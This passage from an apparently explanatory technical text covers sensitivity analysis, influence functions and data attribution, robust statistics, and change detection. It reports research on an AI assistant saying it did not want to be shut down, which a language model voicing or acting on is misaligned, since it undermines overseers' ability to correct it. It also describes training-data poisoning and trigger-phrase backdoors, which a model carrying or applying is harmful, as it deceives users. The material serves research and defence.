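| X₁ + X₂ | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| X₁ + X₁·X₂ | 1 and 0 | 0.75 and 0 | 1 and 0.25 |
| X₁·X₂ | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

The product Y of the two inputs ranges from −1 to 1, and either input can reverse its sign. An engineer who moves one input at a time from the origin sees no change in Y and might conclude that neither input matters. First-order indices also miss the inputs' influence.

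One can estimate the total index T_i by repeatedly drawing random inputs, redrawing only X_i, and dividing half the average squared difference between the two outputs by Var(Y). Estimating both indices for all d inputs from N starting samples takes N·(d + 2) model runs, which is too many for a large network. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Xiao, 2025) extends methods that reuse existing data so that they work on models with more than 10,000 inputs. It also shows that the usual grouping of data into bins of equal probability can bias the estimates substantially, even when the sample is large.

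### Saliency maps and Sobol' explanations of images

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. The simplest version is the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, which takes a single backward pass to compute.

Gradients can miss evidence that a classifier uses. Suppose a cat detector's score is min(1, e₁ + e₂), where e₁ and e₂ measure how visible each eye is, from 0 to 1. With both eyes fully visible, the gradient is zero. Covering one eye doesn't change the score, but covering both reduces it to zero. If each eye is covered independently with probability 1/2, each has a first-order Sobol index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3.

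*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to photographs. The method divides an image into 11 by 11 regions, fades random combinations of regions toward a fixed value, and computes each region's total index. With 32 starting samples, this takes 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs of the classifier. The method doesn't need access to the network's internals.

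To compare explanations, Fel and colleagues grayed out pixels in order of their supposed importance. If an explanation is faithful, the classifier's score should drop quickly. The table gives the results for 2,000 images, and lower values are better.

| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Covering one region at a time | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
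| Plain gradient | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| GradCAM (gradients at a late layer) | 0.141 | 0.118 | 0.130 | 0.122 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Total Sobol' index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |

Covering one region at a time did worse than random order on all four networks, and GradCAM did worse on one. The comparison may be slightly unfair to methods that work with regions, because random order scatters gray pixels over the whole image and may disrupt a classifier faster than graying out one region after another. But the Sobol' method, which also works with regions, beat random order every time. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, did better still on three of the networks.

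In another test, an explanation passed if its highest-scoring pixel lay inside a box around the object. On one set of photographs, an early gradient method called DeconvNet passed 67.5% and 68.6% of the time on two networks, while always choosing the center of the image passed 69.6% of the time. The test assumes that the classifier uses the same parts of the image that people do, so a faithful explanation of a classifier that wrongly relies on the background would fail.

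In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues used a more basic test, replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. If a saliency map shows what the network has learned, randomizing the weights should change the map. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change. Those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, stayed almost the same while only the later layers were random. They still outlined objects convincingly, so a viewer would not have noticed the problem.

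The results of global methods depend on the range of variation the analyst chooses. Fel and colleagues used their global method to explain how models judged the sentiment of film reviews, and compared it with removing one word at a time. On the language model BERT, the better version of their method scored 0.598 and removing single words scored 0.531, where lower scores mean more faithful explanations. Their random masks had removed half the words on average, often including the ones that decided the sentiment. When they removed far fewer words, their score improved to 0.527.

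### Shapley effects and SHAP values

Total indices count each interaction once for every input involved, so they can add up to more than 1. In the product example, they add up to 2. *Shapley effects* avoid this by using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. Players join the team one at a time, and each player's credit is the amount it adds on joining, averaged over all possible orders.

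Shapley effects divide the output's variance among the inputs. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) credits Owen with introducing this use of Shapley values in 2014. When inputs are independent, each input's effect is its first-order index plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. For X₁·X₂, each input gets 0.5. For X₁ + X₁·X₂, X₁ gets 0.875 and X₂ gets 0.125.

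*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) explains that the shares are never negative and always add up to 1. This makes them easy to rank, but they can still be misleading when inputs are correlated. If Y = X₁ and X₂ always equals X₁, each input gets a share of 0.5, even though the model never uses X₂.

*SHAP values*, a popular way of explaining machine-learning models, divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. For X₁·X₂, the average is 0, so each input gets +0.5 at the point (1, 1), −0.5 at (1, −1) and 0 at the origin. A SHAP value therefore describes a single case, unlike a Shapley effect, which describes the model over the whole input range.

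Analysts often average the absolute SHAP values over many cases to get a global measure, which the survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) also describes. The result need not match the variance shares. For X₁ + X₁·X₂, the averages are 0.5 for X₁ and 0.125 for X₂, or 80% and 20% of the total, while the variance shares are 87.5% and 12.5%. Saying that an input accounts for 80% of a model's behavior therefore means little unless the analyst names the measure.

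Exact SHAP values require a prediction for every subset of the inputs, and 121 image regions have about 10³⁶ subsets. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, samples subsets and replaces the missing inputs with background values. Some of the resulting inputs may be unlike anything the model was trained on.

### Swapping parts of a language model

Researchers also apply sensitivity analysis to the components inside a network. The usual test sets a component's output to zero and measures the damage. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, add a second test, in which they replace the output with what the same component produced for another prompt. For both tests they compute

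(average squared change in the score) / (2 × variance of the score),

where the score measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to a wrong one. This is the formula for estimating a total Sobol' index, except that the replacements come from similar prompts and are not independent draws.

GPT-2 small completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When Guo and colleagues replaced the output of one component in the model's first layer with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from first to 95th among the model's predictions. Across 500 pairs of prompts, this component ranked first of 24 by their method, but only 9th, 11th and 13th by three standard measures. Replacing its output had 2.3 times the effect of deleting it.

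A further experiment suggests that the component mainly passes on what kind of fact the prompt asks for. The effect of a swap fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when both prompts asked for the same kind of fact, such as citizenship, but only to 0.172 when they shared the subject instead.

Guo and colleagues also found an early component of this kind in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both models are much smaller than current commercial ones, and the ranking applies only to the chosen tasks and the last word of the prompt.

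### Errors in published sensitivity analyses

With many inputs, testing one at a time leaves out almost all combinations. If ten inputs can each vary over an equal range, the possible combinations fill a ten-dimensional cube. Every one-at-a-time test lies within the largest ball that fits inside the cube, and this ball fills 0.25% of it. Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, has compared this to "total blindness" about what the model does. That is an overstatement for models whose inputs interact weakly, because separate tests predict the combinations well. But the analyst can't know that interactions are weak without testing some combinations.

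Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. In 57 of them, the researchers had changed one input at a time in a clearly nonlinear model. In another 125, either the method or the linearity of the model was unclear. The share of flawed papers is therefore 20% if all the unclear ones are sound, 37% if they are left out, and 65% if they are counted as flawed. The journal version gives a single figure of 42%.

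The review also classifies derivatives as one-at-a-time methods, even when the adjoint method computes them. This is fair for papers that claim to explain a model's overall uncertainty, but training needs a derivative at one point. The reviewers develop and promote global methods, and they acknowledge that they cannot speak for everyone in the field.

Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why the practice persists. Many researchers learn to think in derivatives, and a change caused by one input is easy to interpret. Moving many inputs at once is more likely to crash the model. It may also reveal that the model's conclusion is too uncertain to be useful, which the people who commissioned the work may not want to hear.

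### Sensitivity of AI benchmark scores

AI evaluations also depend on many choices, including the wording of the prompt and the *temperature*, which sets how randomly a model picks its words. Some recent studies still vary such choices one at a time. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which tests how well language models judge software requirements, changed the set of requirements in one check and the temperature in another. *SEED-SET* (2026), a method for testing the ethics of automated systems, varied the temperature, the prompt and the model in three separate comparisons. Neither design can show whether temperature matters more with one prompt than with another.

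*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) measures how much accuracy varies across prompt templates and how well model rankings agree between templates. Saltelli and colleagues would call the accuracy measurement an uncertainty analysis, because it measures the total variation without tracing it to particular features of the prompt. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) performs a local analysis, using a derivative to estimate how a small change in the model's internal representation of a prompt affects the output.

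Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, come closer to a global analysis. They made changes that should not affect the right answer, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases, and recorded whether each model answered each question correctly under each change. They then split the variance of these results into

Var(average result for each question) + average of Var(result | question).

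The *brittleness score*, the second term's share of the total, is the total Sobol' index of the prompt. It was about half for most open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Because each test ran only once, these figures also include any randomness in the models' answers.

A benchmark score can be reliable even when the brittleness score is high. Suppose a test has two questions, A and B, and can be given in two wordings. A model answers only A correctly with one wording and only B with the other. It scores 50% either way, but its brittleness score is 100%. As in the product example, the wording's total index is 1 and its first-order index is 0.

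In practice, however, the benchmark scores changed. For each type of change, the table shows the largest drop in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing within the text | Characters added around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
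| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, so it is weak evidence about large differences between models.

Romanou and colleagues also tested pairs of changes, though only for one model, Qwen3-8B, on the knowledge test MMLU. Some pairs reduced accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single change did, and the order of the two changes mattered, so testing each change alone would have missed these effects.

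*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) examines interactions more thoroughly in language models that grade texts. It tests 40 pairs of rating scales with every combination of task, prompting method and model, so it can separate the effect of each choice from their interactions. The best of these recent designs therefore avoid the main error that Saltelli and colleagues found, but they cover only a few of the settings that can affect a score.

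The number of runs required is one obstacle to testing more combinations of settings. With six settings that each have two options, changing one at a time takes 7 runs, while testing every combination takes 64. A well-chosen half of the combinations, 32 runs, is enough to estimate the effect of every setting and the interaction between every pair, if interactions among four or more settings are negligible.

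## Sensitivity of a model to its training data

A model's output also depends on its training data, and some of that data may be wrong. Statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1960s. If a thermometer gives nine readings of 10 and one of 1,000, the mean is 109, far from every reading, but the median is still 10.

### Contamination, influence and breakdown

In 1964 Peter Huber proposed the *contamination model*, in which the data come from the distribution

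(1 − ε)·P + ε·Q.

P is the distribution the statistician assumes, ε is the share of bad data, and Q is the unknown distribution of the bad data. This is an uncertainty set for data, and Huber used it to pose a min-max problem: find the estimator with the smallest variance under the worst Q. If P is Gaussian and the bad data are symmetric around the true value, the best estimator minimizes a loss that is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold k. No single reading can then pull on the estimate with a force greater than k. For the ten readings and k = 1.5, the estimate m solves

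9·(10 − m) + 1.5 = 0,

which gives 10.17.

Frank Hampel's *influence function* (1974) is the rate at which an estimate changes as a small share of the data moves to a given value x. For the mean, it is x minus the mean, which has no limit. For the median of a standard normal distribution, its size never exceeds about 1.25. The *breakdown point* applies to larger shares of bad data. It is the smallest share that can move an estimate arbitrarily far.

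| Estimator | Estimate from the ten readings | Influence of one reading | Bad readings that cause breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 109 | unlimited | 1 of 10 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest reading | 10 | limited | 2 of 10 |
| Huber's estimator, k = 1.5 | 10.17 | limited | 5 of 10 |
| Median | 10 | limited | 5 of 10 |

Robustness again costs some ordinary performance. With clean Gaussian data, the median needs about 57% more readings than the mean to be equally precise.

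### The influence of one training example

The same idea applies to a model whose parameters θ minimize the average loss J(θ) over n training examples. Suppose a developer gives one example z a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum, the gradient of J(θ) + ε·L(z, θ) is zero. If the parameters move by a small amount Δθ, the gradient of J changes by about H·Δθ, where the *Hessian* H is the matrix of second derivatives of J. Therefore

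H·Δθ + ε·∇L(z, θ) = 0, so Δθ = −ε·H⁻¹·∇L(z, θ).

Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying the resulting Δθ by the gradient of the loss on a test example predicts how much that loss will change. The Hessian measures how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves as the parameters move in each direction, so an example has more influence if its gradient points in a direction of low curvature.

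For the ten thermometer readings, if the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for the reading of 1,000 is 109 − 1,000 = −891. The formula predicts that removing this reading lowers the mean by 89.1, but the mean falls by 99. The prediction is 10% too small because the formula is accurate only when the removed reading has a small weight, and here its weight is one tenth. If it were one of a thousand readings, the error would be 0.1%.

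*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this method to deep learning. The paper assumes that the parameters minimize the training loss and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, so it has a single minimum. Deep networks usually violate these assumptions because their loss has many minima and developers often stop training before reaching one.

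Inverting the Hessian of a network with a million parameters would take about 10¹⁸ operations, so Koh and Liang instead approximated the vector H⁻¹·∇L for the test example, using a repeated calculation that takes about as much computation as a gradient each time. As with the backward pass of the adjoint method, this one vector gives the influence of every training example. On a logistic regression that classified handwritten digits, the predicted changes closely matched the results of removing each of the 500 most influential images, one at a time, and retraining.

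### The dispute over deep networks

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested the formula on networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. It compared the predicted order of the training examples with the order found by retraining, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. The correlation was 0.97 when training penalized large weights and 0.51 when it did not. Widening a network from 8 to 50 neurons per layer reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. In deeper networks, the estimates were often wrong.

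Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates accurately approximate something other than the effect of retraining without an example. They found three main reasons for the difference. Retraining from scratch may lead to a different minimum. The usual calculation adds a damping term to make the Hessian invertible, and this term keeps the parameters close to their old values. If the original training stopped early, further training changes the network even if no example is removed.

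Bae and colleagues defined the *proximal Bregman response function*, which includes all three effects. It describes the parameters that result from raising the loss on one example while penalizing changes to the network's other predictions and to its parameters. The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with this function and with the results of two kinds of retraining.

| Network, handwritten digits | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished network | Proximal response |
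|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

For each network, only 20 examples were tested, each by retraining without it, so the low correlations are imprecise, but the contrast with the last column is large. The reply defends influence functions as a way to find mislabelled examples, a task that does not require predicting the effect of retraining exactly. That defence doesn't help a developer who wants to know what the model would have done if trained without a particular example.

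### Influence in large language models

Before 2023, researchers had applied influence functions to networks with at most 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to networks with up to 52 billion, using an approximation called EK-FAC. The full Hessian for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a trillion entries. EK-FAC replaces it with two matrices of a million entries each and a million correction factors.

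Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced an AI assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, these texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the statement but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential texts included a science-fiction scene about a spaceship's computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert. This suggests that larger models generalize more from themes than from shared words. But even for the larger models, influence fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

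Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training data and analysed only some of each network's layers. They also checked their estimates against the proximal response instead of against retrained networks, so the results do not show that removing these texts would have changed the statement.

### Accuracy and cost of current attribution methods

*Data attribution* estimates how training examples affect a model's behavior. Researchers now usually test these estimates with the *linear datamodeling score*. They retrain the model many times, each time leaving out a random subset of the training data, and add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual changes in the model's output.

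*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) greatly improved this score by abandoning the Hessian formula. It instead differentiates backward through every training step, so it doesn't need to assume that training reached a minimum. Suppose the estimate in the thermometer example starts at 0 and training stops after one gradient step of size 0.5, which gives 54.5. If the reading of 1,000 were removed and the other readings kept their weights, the same step would give 4.5, which is 50 lower. Differentiating through the step predicts exactly this fall, while the Hessian formula predicts a fall of 94.6.

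With 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. Earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC is less accurate when 20% of the data is removed, because a derivative describes only small changes. It also requires training to respond smoothly to changes in the data, which may mean altering the training procedure. Its predictions apply only to training runs with the same starting parameters and order of examples.

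Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared four methods on the language model GPT-2, using 400 retrained models.

| Method | How it treats training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Uses only the final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses only the final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

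MAGIC was also used to find the training tokens that most improved a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

According to Ilyas and Engstrom, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation to explain each output as to train the model, so explaining 1,000 outputs would take as much as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. EK-FAC needs more computation than MAGIC for a single output, but barely more for further ones. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces MAGIC's computation by differentiating weighted sums of many outputs and estimating the separate influences from the results. For a given number of passes through training, its estimates were better than those of existing methods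 on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

The standard test requires hundreds of training runs, which is impractical for much larger models. *LoRIF* (2026), which covers models with up to 70 billion parameters, instead measures whether a little extra training on the selected examples makes the output more likely. This substitute agreed well with the standard score for most methods on GPT-2, but that is only weak evidence that it would agree on a model hundreds of times larger.

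Adding up separate scores can also miss joint effects. In an example from *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), a model succeeds if its training data include group 1 or 2, and also group 3 or 4. Removing any single group changes nothing, but removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the model fail. Shapley values give each group a quarter of the credit, so the total for groups 1 and 2 equals the total for groups 1 and 3, even though a model trained on the first pair fails and one trained on the second succeeds. Near-duplicates in real training data could hide one another's influence in the same way.

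### How few data points reverse a conclusion

The standard attribution test removes random subsets. A worst-case analyst asks instead for the smallest subset whose removal reverses a conclusion. Checking every subset is impossible, since there are about 10³³ ways to choose 10 points from 10,000. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, proposed an approximation:

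1. Compute each data point's influence on the result.
2. Sort the points by how strongly they support the conclusion.
3. Add up the influences from the top until their sum is large enough to reverse it.
4. Remove those points and repeat the original analysis.

If the conclusion changes in the last step, it is certainly fragile. If it does not change, another subset might still reverse it, so the method gives only a lower bound on the worst case. The approximation works best for small subsets, as *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) explains in applying the method to biology.

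Broderick, Giordano and Meager found that removing less than 1% of the data reversed some results from prominent economics studies, even when the standard errors were small. A standard error measures the variation between random samples, so it shrinks as the sample grows, but sensitivity to removing a fixed share of the data need not shrink. Suppose a treatment has an average effect of 0.05 and individual results vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. The average is five standard errors above zero with 10,000 people and 50 with a million, but in both cases removing the 3% of people with the highest results makes the average negative.

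The people a survey fails to reach may differ from the rest, and a policy based on the survey may apply to a somewhat different population. In those cases, a conclusion that depends on 1% of the sample deserves less trust than its standard error suggests. The conclusion may still be true, since data rarely go missing in the worst possible way.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the test to leaderboards on which people or AI judges choose the better of two answers. These leaderboards give each model i a score θ_i and assume that it beats model j with probability

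1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

The table shows how many comparisons they had to remove to swap first and second place.

| Ranking | Comparisons removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

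The top two models on Chatbot Arena were versions of GPT-4, and both removed votes were losses by one of them, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large influence under this formula because, if a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss affects its score 19 times as much as a win.

The basketball result suggests that rankings outside AI can be fragile in the same way. Huang and colleagues found that sensitivity depends on the gap between the top two competitors' scores, and the fragility arises when that gap is small. Their test therefore gives good reason to treat the top two models as tied, but little reason to doubt the difference between 1st and 43rd place. MT-bench was more robust, possibly because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions.

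### Robust estimation in many dimensions

The median has no simple equivalent for data with many dimensions. Suppose each data point has 10,000 coordinates, and the clean points have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each. An attacker replaces 10% of the points with the point (1, 1, …, 1). Each coordinate of a bad point looks ordinary, and its distance from the centre is 100, the same as for a typical clean point. But the bad points move the mean by 0.1 in every coordinate, a total distance of 10. Taking the median of each coordinate gives an even larger error of 14.

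John Tukey proposed a multidimensional median in 1975 that limits this error, but computing it is NP-hard in general. In 2016 a group led by Ilias Diakonikolas and, separately, Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala published the first efficient methods whose error grows little or not at all with the number of dimensions. One of these methods, *filtering*, works because a small share of bad points can move the mean far only by increasing the variance in some direction. In the example, the variance along (1, 1, …, 1) is about 900, compared with about 1 in other directions. The algorithm finds the direction with the largest variance, removes the points furthest out along it, and repeats until no direction has an unusually large variance.

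The guarantee requires a known limit on the variance of the clean data and enough data to measure the variance in every direction. Without that limit, the algorithm cannot distinguish an attack from a small group of unusual but genuine examples, and it may remove the genuine examples.

### Poisoned training data

*Data poisoning* means adding or altering training examples to change how a model behaves. Koh and Liang showed that influence functions can guide such an attack. The attacker differentiates the influence formula with respect to the pixels of a training image, then changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss on a chosen test image. The altered training images looked unchanged to people but made the trained network misclassify the chosen test images.

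In 2018 Diakonikolas and colleagues turned filtering into a defence called Sever. It trains a model, computes each example's gradient, removes examples that are extreme in the direction where the gradients vary most, and trains again. If the clean gradients do not vary too much, Sever ends at parameters where the gradient of the clean loss is at most about a constant times √ε. If the loss is convex, the clean loss is then also close to its minimum. For a deep network, only the limit on the gradient holds, and the network could still be at a poor local minimum.

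Even a guarantee of low average loss on clean data would not rule out a *backdoor*, which changes a model's behavior only when the input contains a trigger. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so the backdoor hardly affects the average. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 250 poisoned documents. All of the models learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

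Another defence gives a guarantee that does not depend on convexity. In 2020 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each part, and taking a majority vote. Adding or removing one example changes only one model. If 35 of 50 models vote for one label and 15 for another, nine changes cannot alter the result. But each model trains on only a fiftieth of the data. To withstand 250 added documents, the winning answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes, so the developer would have to train more than 500 models, each on less than 0.2% of the data.

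## Detecting that a process has changed

Robust estimators and influence functions work on a finished data set. Observations of a running process arrive one at a time, and the process may change at any moment. *Change detection* means deciding from the observations so far whether it has changed. A good method raises an alarm soon after a change and rarely before one.

Suppose a machine fills bottles with independent Gaussian errors that have a mean of 0 ml and a standard deviation of 1 ml. At some unknown bottle, a worn valve raises the mean to 1 ml. A single reading is weak evidence of the change, because errors of 1 ml are common even when the valve is sound.

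### Shewhart's chart and Page's cumulative sum

Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs introduced the control chart in the 1920s. In its simplest form, an engineer plots each reading and raises an alarm when one exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 3.09 ml, a sound machine triggers one false alarm per 1,000 bottles on average. After the valve wears out, only 1.8% of readings exceed the limit, so the alarm comes after 55 bottles on average.

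In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive readings. The *log-likelihood ratio* of a reading is the logarithm of how many times more probable the reading is after the change than before it. In the bottle example, it is x − 0.5 for a reading x. Page's *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, starts at zero and follows

S = max(0, S + log-likelihood ratio),

with an alarm when S reaches a threshold. The log-likelihood ratio averages −0.5 before the change and +0.5 after it, so S stays near zero and then climbs. Without the floor at zero, a long period of normal readings would push S far below zero, and a change would take much longer to show.

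In this made-up example, the valve wears out after the fourth bottle.

| Bottle | Reading x | x − 0.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 1.7 | +1.2 | 3.5 |

No reading comes close to Shewhart's limit of 3.09. If S keeps rising by 0.5 per bottle, it will reach a threshold of 6.9 after about seven more bottles. S was last at zero after bottle 4, so the best estimate is that the process changed at bottle 5.

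Basseville and Nikiforov, in *Detection of Abrupt Changes* (1993), trace the rule to Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s. Wald's test adds up log-likelihood ratios until the sum reaches an upper limit, which favours one hypothesis, or a lower limit, which favours the other. Page restarted the test each time it ended in favour of "no change" and suggested zero as the lower limit.

The next table gives the average number of bottles from the change to the alarm. Both methods give one false alarm per 1,000 bottles, which requires a threshold of about 5.1 for this cumulative sum.

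| New average error | Shewhart's chart | Cumulative sum designed for 1 ml |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ml | 208 | 39 |
| 1 ml | 55 | 10.5 |
| 2 ml | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| 3 ml | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 4 ml | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The cumulative sum is much faster for small changes and slightly slower for large ones. An engineer can also apply Shewhart's chart to averages of several bottles. With samples of ten, the chart detects a change to 1 ml in about 12.5 bottles if the change comes at the start of a sample, but it needs at least ten bottles to detect even a very large error.

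### The trade-off between false alarms and delay

A threshold of ln 1000, or about 6.9, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 bottles before a false alarm. The proof uses a related quantity, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. It starts at R = 0 and follows

R = (1 + R)·L,

where L is the likelihood ratio itself, without the logarithm. Before a change L averages exactly 1, so R grows by 1 per bottle on average. If an engineer stops when R first reaches 1,000, the average number of bottles so far equals the average final value of R, which is at least 1,000. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, use this argument for the Shiryaev–Roberts method, and newer methods called e-detectors rely on a similar one.

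The result also applies to the cumulative sum, S. R adds up the evidence for every possible starting point of the change, while e^S includes only the starting point with the strongest evidence. S therefore cannot reach ln 1000 before R reaches 1,000.

After the change, S rises by an average of 0.5 per bottle, so to first order the delay is 6.9/0.5, or about 14 bottles. This average rise is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D, the average log-likelihood ratio after the change. For a Gaussian whose mean shifts by m standard deviations, D is m²/2, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect at the same threshold.

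The guarantee of 1,000 bottles is conservative. The actual average before a false alarm is about 6,400 bottles, because S usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. Lowering the threshold to 5.1 brings the average down to 1,000 and shortens the delay to 10.5 bottles.

Raising the threshold by ln 10 makes false alarms about ten times rarer and adds only 4.6 bottles to the delay. No method can do fundamentally better, because the shortest achievable delay also grows as the logarithm of the time between false alarms, divided by D.

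### What the optimality theorems guarantee

Gary Lorden formulated the problem in worst-case terms in 1971. Bartroff and Tartakovsky write in *Beyond boundaries* (2024) that much of his early work on change detection grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

Lorden judged a method by its largest average delay across every possible time of change and every possible sequence of earlier readings. The best method has the smallest worst-case delay among methods whose false alarms are rare enough. Lorden proved that the cumulative sum approaches this optimum as false alarms become rarer, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal.

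For the cumulative sum, the worst earlier readings are those that leave S at zero when the process changes. If S is 3 at that moment, the alarm comes about six bottles sooner. The worst-case average delay is therefore the same as the average delay for a change at the first bottle, which is easy to simulate.

Veeravalli and Banerjee call Lorden's measure somewhat pessimistic, since the earlier readings are rarely the worst possible. Moshe Pollak proposed averaging the delay over earlier readings that caused no alarm and taking the worst case only over the time of the change. By this measure, methods based on the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic come within a constant of the best possible delay. The cumulative sum is also optimal in the limit of rare false alarms.

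Both criteria are min-max problems, but they guard against less uncertainty than those in robust control. The adversary chooses when the change happens and, in Lorden's version, the observations before it. It cannot alter the distributions before and after the change, which the engineer must know exactly.

### Shiryaev's Bayesian alternative

Albert Shiryaev's approach, from the early 1960s, treats the time of the change as random. If the valve has a probability ρ of wearing out at each bottle, the engineer can track the probability p that it has already done so. Each reading updates p in two steps:

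q = p + (1 − p)·ρ, then p = q·L / (q·L + 1 − q).

The first step allows for a change at the current bottle, and the second applies Bayes' rule. Shiryaev proved that raising an alarm when p passes a threshold gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. For the nine readings above and ρ = 1%, p stays at or below 2% for the first four bottles and reaches 55% at the ninth.

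Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated this method with the same two distributions and the same ρ.

| Alarm when p reaches | Probability of a false alarm | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 6.9 |
| 99% | 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 99.9% | 0.056% | 18.6 |

An engineer may know ρ from studies of how long valves last. Without such data, the Bayesian guarantee depends on a guess about ρ. If the valve wears out once in 100,000 bottles, an engineer who assumes ρ = 1% and waits for p to reach 99% will get mostly false alarms. Lorden's criterion avoids this problem because it doesn't need a probability for the time of the change.

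### Changes of unknown size

Engineers rarely know in advance how large a change will be. If the average error moves to 0.4 ml, a cumulative sum designed for 1 ml tends to fall by 0.1 per bottle even after the change. With a threshold of 6.9, it raises an alarm after about 120 bottles, and only because a run of high readings eventually occurs by chance.

The *generalized likelihood ratio* replaces the unknown size with whatever size fits the data best. For the bottles, it is the largest value, over all possible starting points, of

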